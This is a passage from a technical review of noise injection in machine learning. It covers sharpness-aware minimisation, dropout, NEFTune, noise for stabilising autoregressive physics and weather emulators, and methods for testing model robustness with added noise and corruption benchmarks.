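SAM worked better than random noise when the test noise was small, but worse when it was large. Increasing the SAM radius didn't make up the difference, and with the largest radius, accuracy at σ = 0.07 fell to 19.0%. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to early training, when large SAM steps quickly lead into flat regions where the gradients are tiny and learning stalls. Ramping delays the large steps until the network has learned something.

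Simulations of two real memory technologies gave the same pattern. On resistive memory, which has large errors, ramped random noise raised accuracy from 65.6% to 74.3%. On a type of flash memory with small errors, ramped SAM raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.8%, while random noise lowered it slightly.

### How larger weights cancel the noise

Jacobson and colleagues scaled the noise to the weights because training can overcome noise of a fixed size by making everything else bigger.

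Suppose a layer produces a signal z, and an engineer adds noise ε to it. If training multiplies the layer's weights by 10, the signal becomes 10z but the noise is still ε. Many networks follow such a layer with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals to a standard size. When it divides by 10, the next layer receives z + ε/10. The network then computes the same function as before with a tenth of the noise, and the penalty meant to smooth that function, which depends on the noise variance σ², is a hundred times smaller.

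In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) observed this in LeNet-5, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise to one layer at a time and ran each test with free weights and with weights restricted to between −1 and 1. In networks with batch normalisation, the free weights in the noisy layer grew to between 13 and 51 times the average size of the restricted ones. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7, so the weights hardly grew.

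Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise, because it grows with the signal. Borras and colleagues found that networks trained with very strong multiplicative noise instead separated the signals in the noisy layer into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. Zero times any random number is still zero, so later layers could distinguish the groups even though the noise had scrambled the exact values. With batch normalisation, noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ in some layers reduced the network's accuracy by no more than ten percentage points.

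*Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) adds a node that feeds only random numbers into the network, through trainable weights. The noise penalises curvature while those weights are large, and the design lets training reduce it later by shrinking them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, networks trained this way handled noisy images about as well as networks trained on noisy images, at the noise level those networks had been trained on, and were much more accurate on clean images.

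An engineer can keep the noise from disappearing by restricting the weights or making the noise proportional to them. Borras and colleagues expect a physical chip's own limits to cap the weights.

### Does flatness predict accuracy on new data?

Many researchers use weight noise and SAM because they believe flat minima give better accuracy on new data. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* calls the idea widely accepted, and *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) refers to growing experimental and theoretical evidence for it. The intuition is that a new dataset has a slightly different loss surface from the training set. If the minimum shifts a little, the loss stays low for a model in a flat minimum but may rise sharply for a model in a narrow one.

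Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for fine-tuning. The gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training set is at most of the order of √(αr²/n), where n is the number of training examples, r is the limit on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and α is an upper limit on the summed curvature. Flatter models have a smaller upper bound on the gap, but the flatter of two models does not necessarily have the smaller gap.

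The main objection is that networks computing the same function can have different curvature. For example, the network f(x) = a × max(0, bx), trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, has zero squared error and a summed curvature of 4 when a = 1 and b = 1. Changing to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the output unchanged at every x, and therefore the accuracy on new data, but raises the summed curvature to about 200. In a network with batch normalisation, multiplying the weights before the normalisation by 10 also leaves the outputs unchanged, but divides the curvature by 100.

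Researchers have responded with measures that try to account for the scale of the weights, but these measures are not on a common scale. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports three measures for each kind of network it tests. For one group trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the values were about 0.00002, 0.047 and 81.

The results for ResNet-18 also count against a simple link between flatness and accuracy. Training with strong random noise made the network far less sensitive to changes in its weights, yet its clean accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. SAM raised clean accuracy to 81.2% with a small radius but lowered it to 72.3% with a large one. SAM's success at small radii may have causes other than flatness. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) cites one paper titled "Flatness is necessary, neural collapse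 is not" and another whose title includes the claim that sharpness-minimising algorithms "do not only minimize sharpness".

Flatness is a good guide to how disturbing the weights will affect a network, provided that flatness is measured on the same scale as the disturbance. It is a much less reliable predictor of accuracy on new data, especially when comparing networks that differ in design or in the size of their weights.

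### Dropout as multiplicative noise

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented dropout as a remedy for overfitting in large networks. At each training step, dropout sets each signal to zero with probability p and, in the usual modern version, multiplies the remaining signals by 1/(1 − p). Each signal's random multiplier therefore has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). For p = 0.5, the multiplier is either 0 or 2 and its variance is 1.

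Linear regression shows what this does to the weights. The prediction is a sum of terms wⱼxⱼ, and dropout on the inputs turns each term into mⱼwⱼxⱼ. Since the multipliers are independent and average 1, the average squared error on one example is exactly

(y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + [p/(1 − p)] Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is the same penalty that Kolomyaki and colleagues' multiplicative noise adds in a linear model, with p/(1 − p) in place of κ². *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) uses the same penalty in matrix form. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is y = 2x, the best slope becomes 2(1 − p), which is 1.8 for p = 0.1 and 1 for p = 0.5.

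The penalty also favors spreading weight over several inputs. Suppose two inputs are always identical, with a mean square of 1, and their weights need to add up to 2. The penalty is 4p/(1 − p) if one input has all the weight, and half that if the weight is split equally. A network trained with dropout therefore relies less on any single unit.

An ordinary ridge penalty penalises a weight of 2 equally whatever its input. Dropout penalises that weight a fiftieth as much for a word that appears in 1% of documents as for a word that appears in half of them. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) derives a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier, although dropout is only approximately equivalent to a penalty in that case. The paper concludes that dropout favours features that are rare but useful.

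In deep networks, the penalty is only part of dropout's effect. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated dropout's change to the average loss from the randomness it adds to each training step. Both acted as regularisation, and the randomness had an effect similar to that of training on small batches. When they replaced dropout with formulas for the two effects, they got similar results.

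### Do large language models still use dropout?

Most published recipes for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, no longer include dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three language models from 2018 to 2020, and to no reported dropout in Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) agree that dropout has largely disappeared from pretraining, and note that Google's PaLM used it only in fine-tuning.

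Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout helps in pretraining. They pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and also tried dropout during only the first 35% of training. The models without any dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Pretraining usually goes through the text once, so the model has little chance to memorise particular examples. Dropout then has little overfitting to remove, but its noise still adds bias.

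Dropout becomes more useful when text is scarce and a model is trained on the same text many times. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 120 passes through the same 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With ordinary training, the model overfitted. Dropout at a rate of 0.1, in the layers that process each token separately, raised the average score on six tests from 46.8% to 51.3%. A rate of 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stopped the overfitting but did little to improve the scores.

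Some of that gain was possible without noise. When Gao and colleagues left out dropout and raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the average score was 50.0%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second loss, computed on text with randomly hidden tokens, to models that already had strong, carefully tuned weight decay. For a model with 1.4 billion weights and 100 million different tokens, this lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The method hides tokens in the input instead of switching off units, so these results are only indirect evidence about dropout.

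Elhoushi and colleagues want to bring back a different kind of dropout, which skips whole layers at random, mainly because a skipped layer needs no computation. In more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion weights, they found settings that saved up to 25% of the training computation with a similar or lower loss. The best settings skipped later layers more often than early ones and reduced the skipping as training went on. Simpler settings made models worse, and in one with 503 million weights, skipping layers at a rate of 0.1 raised the loss on unseen text from 2.110 to 2.170.

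### Noisy embeddings in fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues introduced NEFTune, the method that adds noise to embeddings, in 2023. As *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) describes it, a program draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry of every embedding, then scales these numbers down in proportion to the square root of the total number of entries in the text. The length of the noise vector for the text therefore stays about the same however many words the text has, and each word in a long text gets less noise.

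*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) repeats the main result from the original NEFTune work, in which LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, a test where another language model judges the answers. *Baichuan2-Sum* (2024) reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and software, soon built NEFTune into its TRL training library.

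Later results were more modest. The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) describes a test in which people compared answers from versions of the Chinese model TeleChat trained with and without the noise. The version trained with noise won 55% of the comparisons when training data were limited, but only 48% after training on all 4 million examples. *Retro-li* (2024) tried similar noise in a small model that looks up related passages, and found no improvement in predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Some of the original gain may come from how answers were scored, since NEFTune tends to produce more detailed answers and automatic judges often rate such answers higher.

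Engineers still use NEFTune on small datasets. The 2026 DeepSeek paper applied it to 1,693 sentences of financial text. It takes almost no effort to try, but the TeleChat result gives little reason to expect a benefit when data are plentiful.

### Noise with a chosen structure

Dropout and ordinary Gaussian noise disturb each signal independently, but a real disturbance, such as blur in a photograph, changes many signals together in a particular pattern. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noise with the same pattern gives better protection.

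They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, fed it clean and altered versions of the same images, and recorded how the signals in its second layer changed. From these changes they calculated a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of signals varies together, and drew Gaussian noise with that covariance. They then froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on clean images, with the noise added after the second layer. For comparison, they repeated this with independent noise of the same total variance. They ran each experiment ten times.

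On images with strong motion blur, the network with structured noise scored 64%. The network with independent noise scored 29%, no better than the 30% of the network without noise. Against a strong adversarial attack, the network with structured noise scored 55%, the one with independent noise of equal strength on every signal scored 24%, and the one without noise scored 0%.

For these results, Preble and colleagues took the noise pattern from the same kind and strength of alteration they used in the test. When they took it from a different natural alteration, the benefit mostly vanished. However, patterns from one adversarial attack protected against others, and the pattern from images with Gaussian noise protected about as well. Stronger noise protected better against attacks that exploit the network's gradients but lowered accuracy on clean images.

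## Why does noise steady models that are fed their own predictions?

A weather model that predicts one hour ahead can forecast a week in 168 steps, with each prediction serving as the next input. Researchers call this a rollout. Training usually covers only one step, in which the model receives a true state and the loss compares its output with the next true state. In a rollout, every input after the first is one of the model's own slightly wrong predictions. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, point out that such inputs lie outside the training data, so the model may make larger errors on them, which make the next input even worse. Adding noise to the training inputs puts slightly wrong states into the training data.

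### How small errors build up

*Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) reports errors for MeshGraphNets, a network that simulates cloth, solids and fluids. For a flag in the wind, the typical error was 0.00108 after one step and 0.139 over a full rollout of 400 steps, about 130 times as large.

Suppose the true state is u and the model receives u + e, where e is the error so far. For small e, its output is roughly its output at u plus the Jacobian J times e. Subtracting the true next state gives

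new error ≈ one-step error + J × old error.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* to separate two causes of failure. Ordinary training reduces the one-step error but does not directly limit J.

If the state is a single number, J is just an amplification factor a. With a one-step error of 0.01 at every step, the error after k steps is

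0.01 × (aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

For a = 1.1, the error after 50 steps is about 11.6. For a = 0.9, it stays below 0.1 however long the rollout lasts, because each step removes a tenth of the old error. For a = 1, the one-step errors add up to 0.5 after 50 steps. When a = 1.1, halving the one-step error reduces the final error to 5.8, while lowering a to 1.05 reduces it to 2.1.

The formula holds only while the error is small. The error often levels off once the prediction is as far from the truth as a randomly chosen realistic state would be. In worse cases, the rollout leaves the realistic range and its values grow until the computer can no longer store them.

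An accurate model of a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, must let small errors grow, because two almost identical states of the real system also drift apart. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, distinguish this growth from what they call climate instability, in which a rollout ends up with the wrong long-run behaviour. A good weather model will eventually get the details wrong but keep producing plausible weather.

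### How noise pulls a rollout back

Consider a system described by two numbers, u and v. In every real state v is 0, while u alternates between 1 and −1. A linear model predicts the next u as au + bv and the next v as cu + dv.

Training on clean data gives the correct values a = −1 and c = 0. But v is always 0 in the data, so b and d don't affect the loss and could take any value. If d is 1.1, an error of 0.001 in v grows to 0.12 after 50 steps, even though the model's one-step error on real states is zero.

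If we now add noise of level σ to both inputs and leave the targets clean, the average loss for v gains a term σ²d². The best d is therefore 0, and the model removes any error in v in a single step. The best b is also 0. However, a becomes −1/(1 + σ²), so u slowly shrinks during the rollout. Over 50 steps, u keeps 99.5% of its size with σ = 0.01, but only 61% with σ = 0.1.

The noise acts so unevenly because, as explained earlier, it makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input, mostly in directions where the data hardly vary. In a rollout, those directions lead away from realistic states. Wikner and colleagues give the same explanation for chaotic systems but call it only heuristic, because it describes training without feedback, while a rollout feeds the model's predictions back into it.

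### Noisy measurements and adjusted targets

Recordings from a real instrument already contain noise, but they differ from clean recordings with noise added to the inputs. Their targets contain errors too, and each reading has one fixed error instead of a fresh one every time the program uses it. With enough data, these errors average out if they are independent from one reading to the next. In the example above, the best d is still 0, but an estimate from 100 readings would typically be off by about 0.1.

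Errors that persist are worse. A thermometer in the sun that reads too high now will probably still read too high in a minute. If nine tenths of each error in v carries over to the next reading, the best d is 0.9, so the model learns to preserve most of the error. An engineer who adds the noise avoids this problem by using the clean next state as the target, and can also choose σ.

A training target taken from a clean recording can still teach a model to carry an error forward. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to simulate water, sand and a sticky material they call goop as collections of up to about 20,000 particles. The network predicts each particle's acceleration, and the program adds this to the current velocity. Suppose a particle's velocity is 1.0 now and 1.2 at the next step, so its true acceleration is 0.2. If noise raises the input velocity to 1.05, a target of 0.2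 gives a next velocity of 1.25, so the error remains. The researchers therefore subtract the noise from the target, which lowers it to 0.15 and makes the next velocity 1.2 again.

The noise also shifts the particle's position, and a single acceleration cannot correct both position and velocity. Correcting the velocity worked better.

One particle simulator receives the last five velocities of every particle, and its rollouts depended on how the training noise varied across those five. Its developers compared four patterns with the same noise variance on the latest velocity. The best for rollouts was a random walk, in which each velocity's noise is the previous velocity's noise plus a new random number, so the noise accumulates much as errors do in a rollout. An intermediate noise level gave the best rollouts, although one-step accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

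A more direct remedy is to train the network on short rollouts, so that its inputs contain its own errors instead of noise that imitates them. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues note that this takes more computation and, in their experience, may generalize less well to long rollouts than training with noise does.

Training with noise doesn't stabilize every model design. Pfaff and colleagues' simulator, trained with noise on sequences of 400 steps, remained stable when they ran it for 40,000. But when they trained a simpler graph network the same way, including the noise, it couldn't produce stable rollouts of air flowing around a wing.

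### One thousand long predictions

Wikner and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They simulated the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation at 64 points around a ring. The equation is a standard example of chaos, and its solutions are irregular, constantly changing waves.

The model was a reservoir computer, a network with fixed random connections whose internal signals depend on past inputs as well as the current one. Training sets only the output weights, which combine these signals into a prediction, so it amounts to a linear regression. The network was deliberately kept small, at 500 nodes, to make stability hard to achieve.

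One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 in the true system, which is roughly 83 steps here. Each method was tested with 20 random networks, 10 training sets and 5 test sets, giving 1,000 predictions that each lasted 192 Lyapunov times.

The stability test compared the model's next prediction from each predicted state with where the true equation would go from that state in one step. A rollout counted as stable if the average difference was smaller than the distance the real system typically moves in one step. This allows for chaos, since a rollout can differ completely from the true history and still follow the equation at every step.

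The valid times come from a separate set of 7,000 shorter predictions per method. A prediction's valid time ends when its error exceeds 20% of the average distance between two true states. The Jacobian penalty in the table applies only to the slopes with respect to the current input. Wikner and colleagues invented LMNT as a substitute for noise.

| Training method | Stable rollouts out of 1,000 | Median valid time (Lyapunov times) |
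|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 | 0.05 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ridge | 565 | 0.71 |
| Jacobian penalty and ridge | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Noise and ridge | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| LMNT and ridge | 1,000 | 4.27 |

The table compares the methods at their best, with each method's settings chosen first for the most stable rollouts and then for the longest valid time. The best noise level was only about 0.0002, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table has no row for noise alone, but the ridge penalty used with it was tiny. Ridge alone worked best with a penalty about 300 million times stronger, and even then it failed in 435 cases.

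Among the stable rollouts, those produced with ridge alone only roughly matched the true system's power spectrum, which gives the strength of fast and slow fluctuations. Those produced with the three combined methods matched it almost perfectly.

The best settings were close to the point where some rollouts began to fail. Slightly weaker regularisation could lengthen the median valid time, but a few rollouts then eventually became unstable. An engineer should therefore tune the same model differently for forecasting tomorrow's weather than for simulating a century of plausible climate.

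### Why the Jacobian penalty failed on its own

Training with noise is roughly equivalent to adding a Jacobian penalty when the noise is small and the model has no memory, so the second row of the table is surprising. Memory explains part of the gap. In a reservoir computer, noise on one input also disturbs the internal signals at later steps, as does an error in a rollout. The ordinary Jacobian penalty includes only the immediate effect.

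That explains the shorter valid time but not the complete failure without ridge, for which Wikner and colleagues give no reason. The likely cause is that the penalty barely constrains most of the weights. Each output is a weighted sum of 1,065 quantities: a constant, the 64 inputs, the 500 internal signals and their squares. At any moment, the 64 inputs can move these quantities in at most 64 independent directions, and those directions seem to change little over the data. Along the remaining thousand or so, very large weights could cancel each other on the training data but not in a rollout. Ridge penalises every weight, so it would constrain these directions too.

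Linearized Multi-Noise Training, or LMNT, replaces the random numbers with a formula that includes the memory. Imagine training on a very large number of noisy copies of the same sequence. When the noise is small, each output shifts by the sum of the effects of the noise on the current input and on earlier ones. The noises are independent, so their average squared effects add, and the result is a penalty:

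σ² × [(squared slopes with respect to the current input) + (squared slopes with respect to the previous input) + …].

The sum stops after K inputs because the network's memory fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that keeps 60% of its value at each step. The slopes then shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step and their squares by a factor of 0.36, so the first four terms contain 98% of the total.

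With K = 1, LMNT is exactly the Jacobian penalty. With ridge also applied, raising K from 1 to 4 increased the median valid time from 2.88 to 3.92, 4.04 and then 4.27, and a fifth term did not increase it further. The best amount of ridge fell at every step, to a hundred-millionth of its original value. This fits the idea that ridge was covering directions that the Jacobian penalty missed.

LMNT is no more accurate than training with noise, but it is easier to tune. To try a different noise level, an engineer training with noise must run the whole training sequence through the reservoir again, while an engineer using LMNT only multiplies a stored matrix by a different number. Computing that matrix is slow, but using only 20 of the roughly 20,000 training points gave practically the same results, and so did a single calculation at the average input. Wikner and colleagues also mention a preliminary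 test in a model of the Earth's atmosphere, which remained stable for a ten-year run.

### How much noise?

Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates*, tested several noise levels on a network that simulates a bending beam.

| Training noise | One-step error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00028 | 0.190 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00033 | 0.286 |
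| 0.002 | 0.00043 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.00070 | 0.199 |

Noise of 0.002 cut the rollout error by almost four fifths but raised the one-step error by about half, so choosing the noise level by one-step error would have meant using no noise.

Oddly, the weakest noise did worse than none. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, and rollout errors can vary a great deal. When Bazzi and colleagues trained one standard network several times on a related dataset of bending plates, the standard deviation of its rollout error was about a third of the average, while that of its one-step error was under 1%. The gap between 0.190 and 0.286 may therefore be due to chance. The fall to 0.040 is much harder to explain by chance.

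Zhai, Kong and Lai (2022), in *Emergence of a stochastic resonance in machine learning*, found a similar peak in reservoir computers, using the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation on a larger domain and the Mackey-Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the state some time earlier. In physics, stochastic resonance is an effect in which a moderate amount of noise improves a system's response to a weak signal, while too little or too much does not.

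A reservoir computer has several settings that training doesn't adjust, such as how quickly its memory fades. If these are badly chosen, noise might help only by compensating for the bad choices. Zhai and colleagues therefore tried noise levels from 10⁻⁸ to about 0.3 and, at each level, searched for the best values of five other settings. An intermediate level still gave the most accurate short predictions and the most realistic long ones.

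The best noise level was of the same order of magnitude as the model's one-step error without noise. This makes sense if the training noise stands in for the errors that the model will later receive as input. Much weaker noise is too small to represent those errors, and much stronger noise makes the model less sensitive to its input than those errors require. Engineers can measure the one-step error before adding any noise and use it as a starting point for the noise level.

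It is only a starting point, because the best noise level can differ widely between setups. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, Zhai and colleagues found a best level of about 0.0045, roughly twenty times the level Wikner and colleagues found with a different reservoir and a smaller domain.

The name "stochastic resonance" may also imply more than the experiments show. Zhai and colleagues speculate that noise helps the reservoir synchronise with the system it predicts, but they acknowledge that the usual physical model of stochastic resonance is hard to apply here. Performance can peak at an intermediate noise level without any resonance. In the example with u and v, a little noise removes the dangerous error in v, while a lot of noise makes u die away.

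### Building stability into the model

Ainslie and colleagues limit the amplification through the model's design. A direct-step model outputs the whole next state. An integration-constrained model outputs a rate of change, and a standard numerical method uses it to update the current state. In its simplest form, with a time step Δt, the update is

next state = current state + Δt × (network output).

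The Jacobian of this update is the identity plus Δt times the network's own Jacobian. The identity leaves every error unchanged, so when Δt is small, each step multiplies errors by a factor close to 1 unless the network's Jacobian is extremely large. In a direct-step model, a small Δt does not by itself keep this factor close to 1.

They trained 29 models on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, nearly all with Δt = 0.001, and calculated the eigenvalues of each Jacobian. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a step multiplies an error along one direction. The largest eigenvalues of the two direct-step models were 1.049 and 1.062, which over 100 steps would multiply an error by about 120 and 410. For two typical integration-constrained models, the largest eigenvalue was 1.0002, which would multiply an error by only 1.02 over 100 steps. The largest eigenvalue for the linear part of the true equation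 is 1.00025, so these two models amplified errors about as much as they should.

The rollouts were consistent with this. The direct-step models lost all accuracy within tens to hundreds of steps. In the other 27 models, the early error grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in the case a = 1 above.

The calculation needs one derivative of the trained model and no rollout, so it can reveal instability with little compute. A good result doesn't show that the model is accurate, because with a small time step the eigenvalues are close to 1 even if the network has learned the wrong physics. Several of the integration-constrained models drifted away from realistic behaviour in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors kept adding up. Ainslie and colleagues also tested a formula that predicts rollout error from the one-step error and the largest eigenvalue. It worked well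 after ten steps, but with an eigenvalue of 1.0002, amplification adds only 0.1% to the error by then, so the test mainly checked whether summing one-step errors gives the right total.

The comparison covers different networks, numerical methods and loss functions, but not training with noise, so it can't show which remedy is better. The constraint probably helps less when the time step is long. Wikner and colleagues' reservoir also had to learn only the change from one state to the next, because its output layer received the current state directly. Its time step was 0.25, 250 times as long, and without regularisation none of its 1,000 rollouts was stable. The particle and beam simulators also add a predicted change to the current state, and moderate training noise made the rollouts of both more accurate.

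## How does added noise test the accuracy of a model's predictions?

An engineer tests a finished model with noise by keeping its weights fixed and measuring its accuracy at a series of noise levels, starting at σ = 0. At each level above zero, a program adds noise to every test input several times, scores the model's outputs and averages the scores to get one point on the noise curve.

The curve is smoother if the program draws one set of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies that set by each σ. Otherwise, an unlucky draw at one noise level can put a bump in the curve.

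### Wrong answers and changed answers

The program can compare each noisy output with the correct answer or with the model's own clean output. For numerical predictions,

noisy output − correct answer = (clean output − correct answer) + (noisy output − clean output).

Suppose a model outputs 5 when the correct answer is 6, so its squared error is 1. Noise that moves the output to 6 removes the error, and noise that moves it to 4 raises the squared error to 4. If the two are equally likely, the average squared error is 2, which is the squared error without noise (1) plus the average squared change in the output (1). This sum can give the wrong average when the noise tends to push outputs in one direction.

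For a classifier, the second measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and noise turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its flip rate is 16%.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports both measures for small language models that choose between fixed answers. On HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, typos in 20% of the characters lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion weights by 16 percentage points and flipped 28% of its answers. HANS questions have two possible answers, so about 22% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. On descriptions of patients, the same typos flipped at most 3% of the answers. According to the paper, this is because these descriptions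 contain several clues to the same answer, and some survive the typos.

### A bound on the error

Levene and Harris plot an upper bound instead of an average. For each σ, θ is the smallest number such that the model's mean squared error on the noisy test set is at most θ with at least 95% probability. They estimate θ by repeating the test with many random draws. With 1,000 draws, for example, θ would be roughly the 950th smallest error. Dividing θ by the clean error gives a curve that starts near 1.

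For classifiers, a version of the Brier score replaces the squared error. It compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer, and ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for complete confidence in a wrong class.

They tested five networks, each trained on a different dataset, and fitted a Gompertz function to every curve:

θ / clean error ≈ d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

This is a lopsided S-shaped curve that rises from d to a. The number b sets its steepness, and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest. For handwritten digits with noise on all pixels, a was about 31, b was 4.5 and c was 0.40. The fits were very close for all five datasets, although a formula with four adjustable numbers can match many smooth rising curves.

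The table gives the noise level at which the fitted bound reaches twice the clean error, and a robustness index that Levene and Harris use to rank the datasets. A higher index means greater robustness.

| Dataset | Noise level σ at twice the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rates | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 0.40 |
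| Heart disease diagnosis | not reached by σ = 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The network for cancer death rates ranks as the most robust, even though its bound doubles at the lowest noise level. This happens because the index rescales every curve to a 0-to-1 range before comparing them. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the clean error, but it has reached only about 94 times at σ = 1, the strongest noise in the test. Most of the network's decline therefore seems to occur at stronger noise, though this depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the tested range.

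The doubling point is easier to interpret, but it favours inaccurate models because their clean scores are already closer to the score for uninformed guessing. The heart disease network had a clean score of 0.106, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25, only 2.4 times as much. The digit network had a clean score of 0.0137, and giving all ten digits equal probability would score 0.45, about 33 times as much.

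Levene and Harris describe the two regression datasets as a proof of concept. Each has only 31 points, and they tested the networks on the same points they had trained them on. Each network has about 2,200 weights, so it could easily overfit. Error is usually lower on training data than on new data, which inflates every ratio. The paper calls the flu data's single input a temporal index, but its reference list describes vaccination rates for 31 countries in one year. If the input is a country's position in a list, adding noise to it has no clear meaning.

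The digit results use 1,000 of the 10,000 standard test images, enough to show the general shape of the curve but not small differences between models. The 95% figure accounts only for random draws of the noise, so with a different set of test images, the error could exceed the bound more than 5% of the time.

### How much of a difference is chance?

If a model correctly predicts a fraction p of N independent cases, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

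Testing each case with 100 draws of noise gives 100,000 results, but still only 1,000 independent cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation for language models that answer the same questions repeatedly, and the same formula works for repeated draws of noise. With N test items and K draws per item,

(standard error)² = (variance between items)/N + (variance between draws)/(N × K).

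Suppose a model always classifies 800 of 1,000 noisy images correctly and classifies each of the other 200 correctly on half of the random draws of noise. Its accuracy is 90%, the variance between images is 0.04, and the average variance between draws is 0.05. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points with one draw per image and 0.64 with 100 draws. More draws could not reduce it below 0.63 points, because only testing more images reduces the error that comes from the variance between images. An engineer who treated the 100,000 results from 100 draws per image as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.095 points, about a seventh of the correct value.

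Using the same images for the clean and noisy tests makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose noise turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right among 1,000 images, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of images, the difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same images, the difference depends only on the 40 answers that changed. The standard error drops to 0.63 points, and the fall is about three times that.

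Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analyst treats the scores of two models as unrelated, and each model solves about half the problems, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

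### Which features receive noise?

Levene and Harris scale the noise to each feature's standard deviation, which leaves out some errors that could occur in practice. For example, a pixel that is black in every image receives no noise, although a real scanner could put a speck there.

Rounding causes a similar gap. If a whole-number feature has a standard deviation of 1, noise of σ = 0.1 almost never changes its rounded value, while noise of σ = 0.5 changes it about a third of the time. Categories receive no noise and make up 19 of the 28 inputs in the heart disease data, so that network's flat curve is partly due to how few of its inputs received noise. An engineer could randomly swap categories at the rate of real recording errors, but the changed record may describe a different patient with a different correct diagnosis.

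Adding noise to each feature independently can also create impossible inputs. The breast cancer data include the radius and the area of cell nuclei, and the noise can increase the radius while decreasing the area. A model's error on such an input is poor evidence about its errors on real patients.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) extended this kind of test beyond Gaussian noise. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of random noise, and the others include motion blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train models on these corruptions.

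Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's average corruption error over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a stronger network, scored 76.7.

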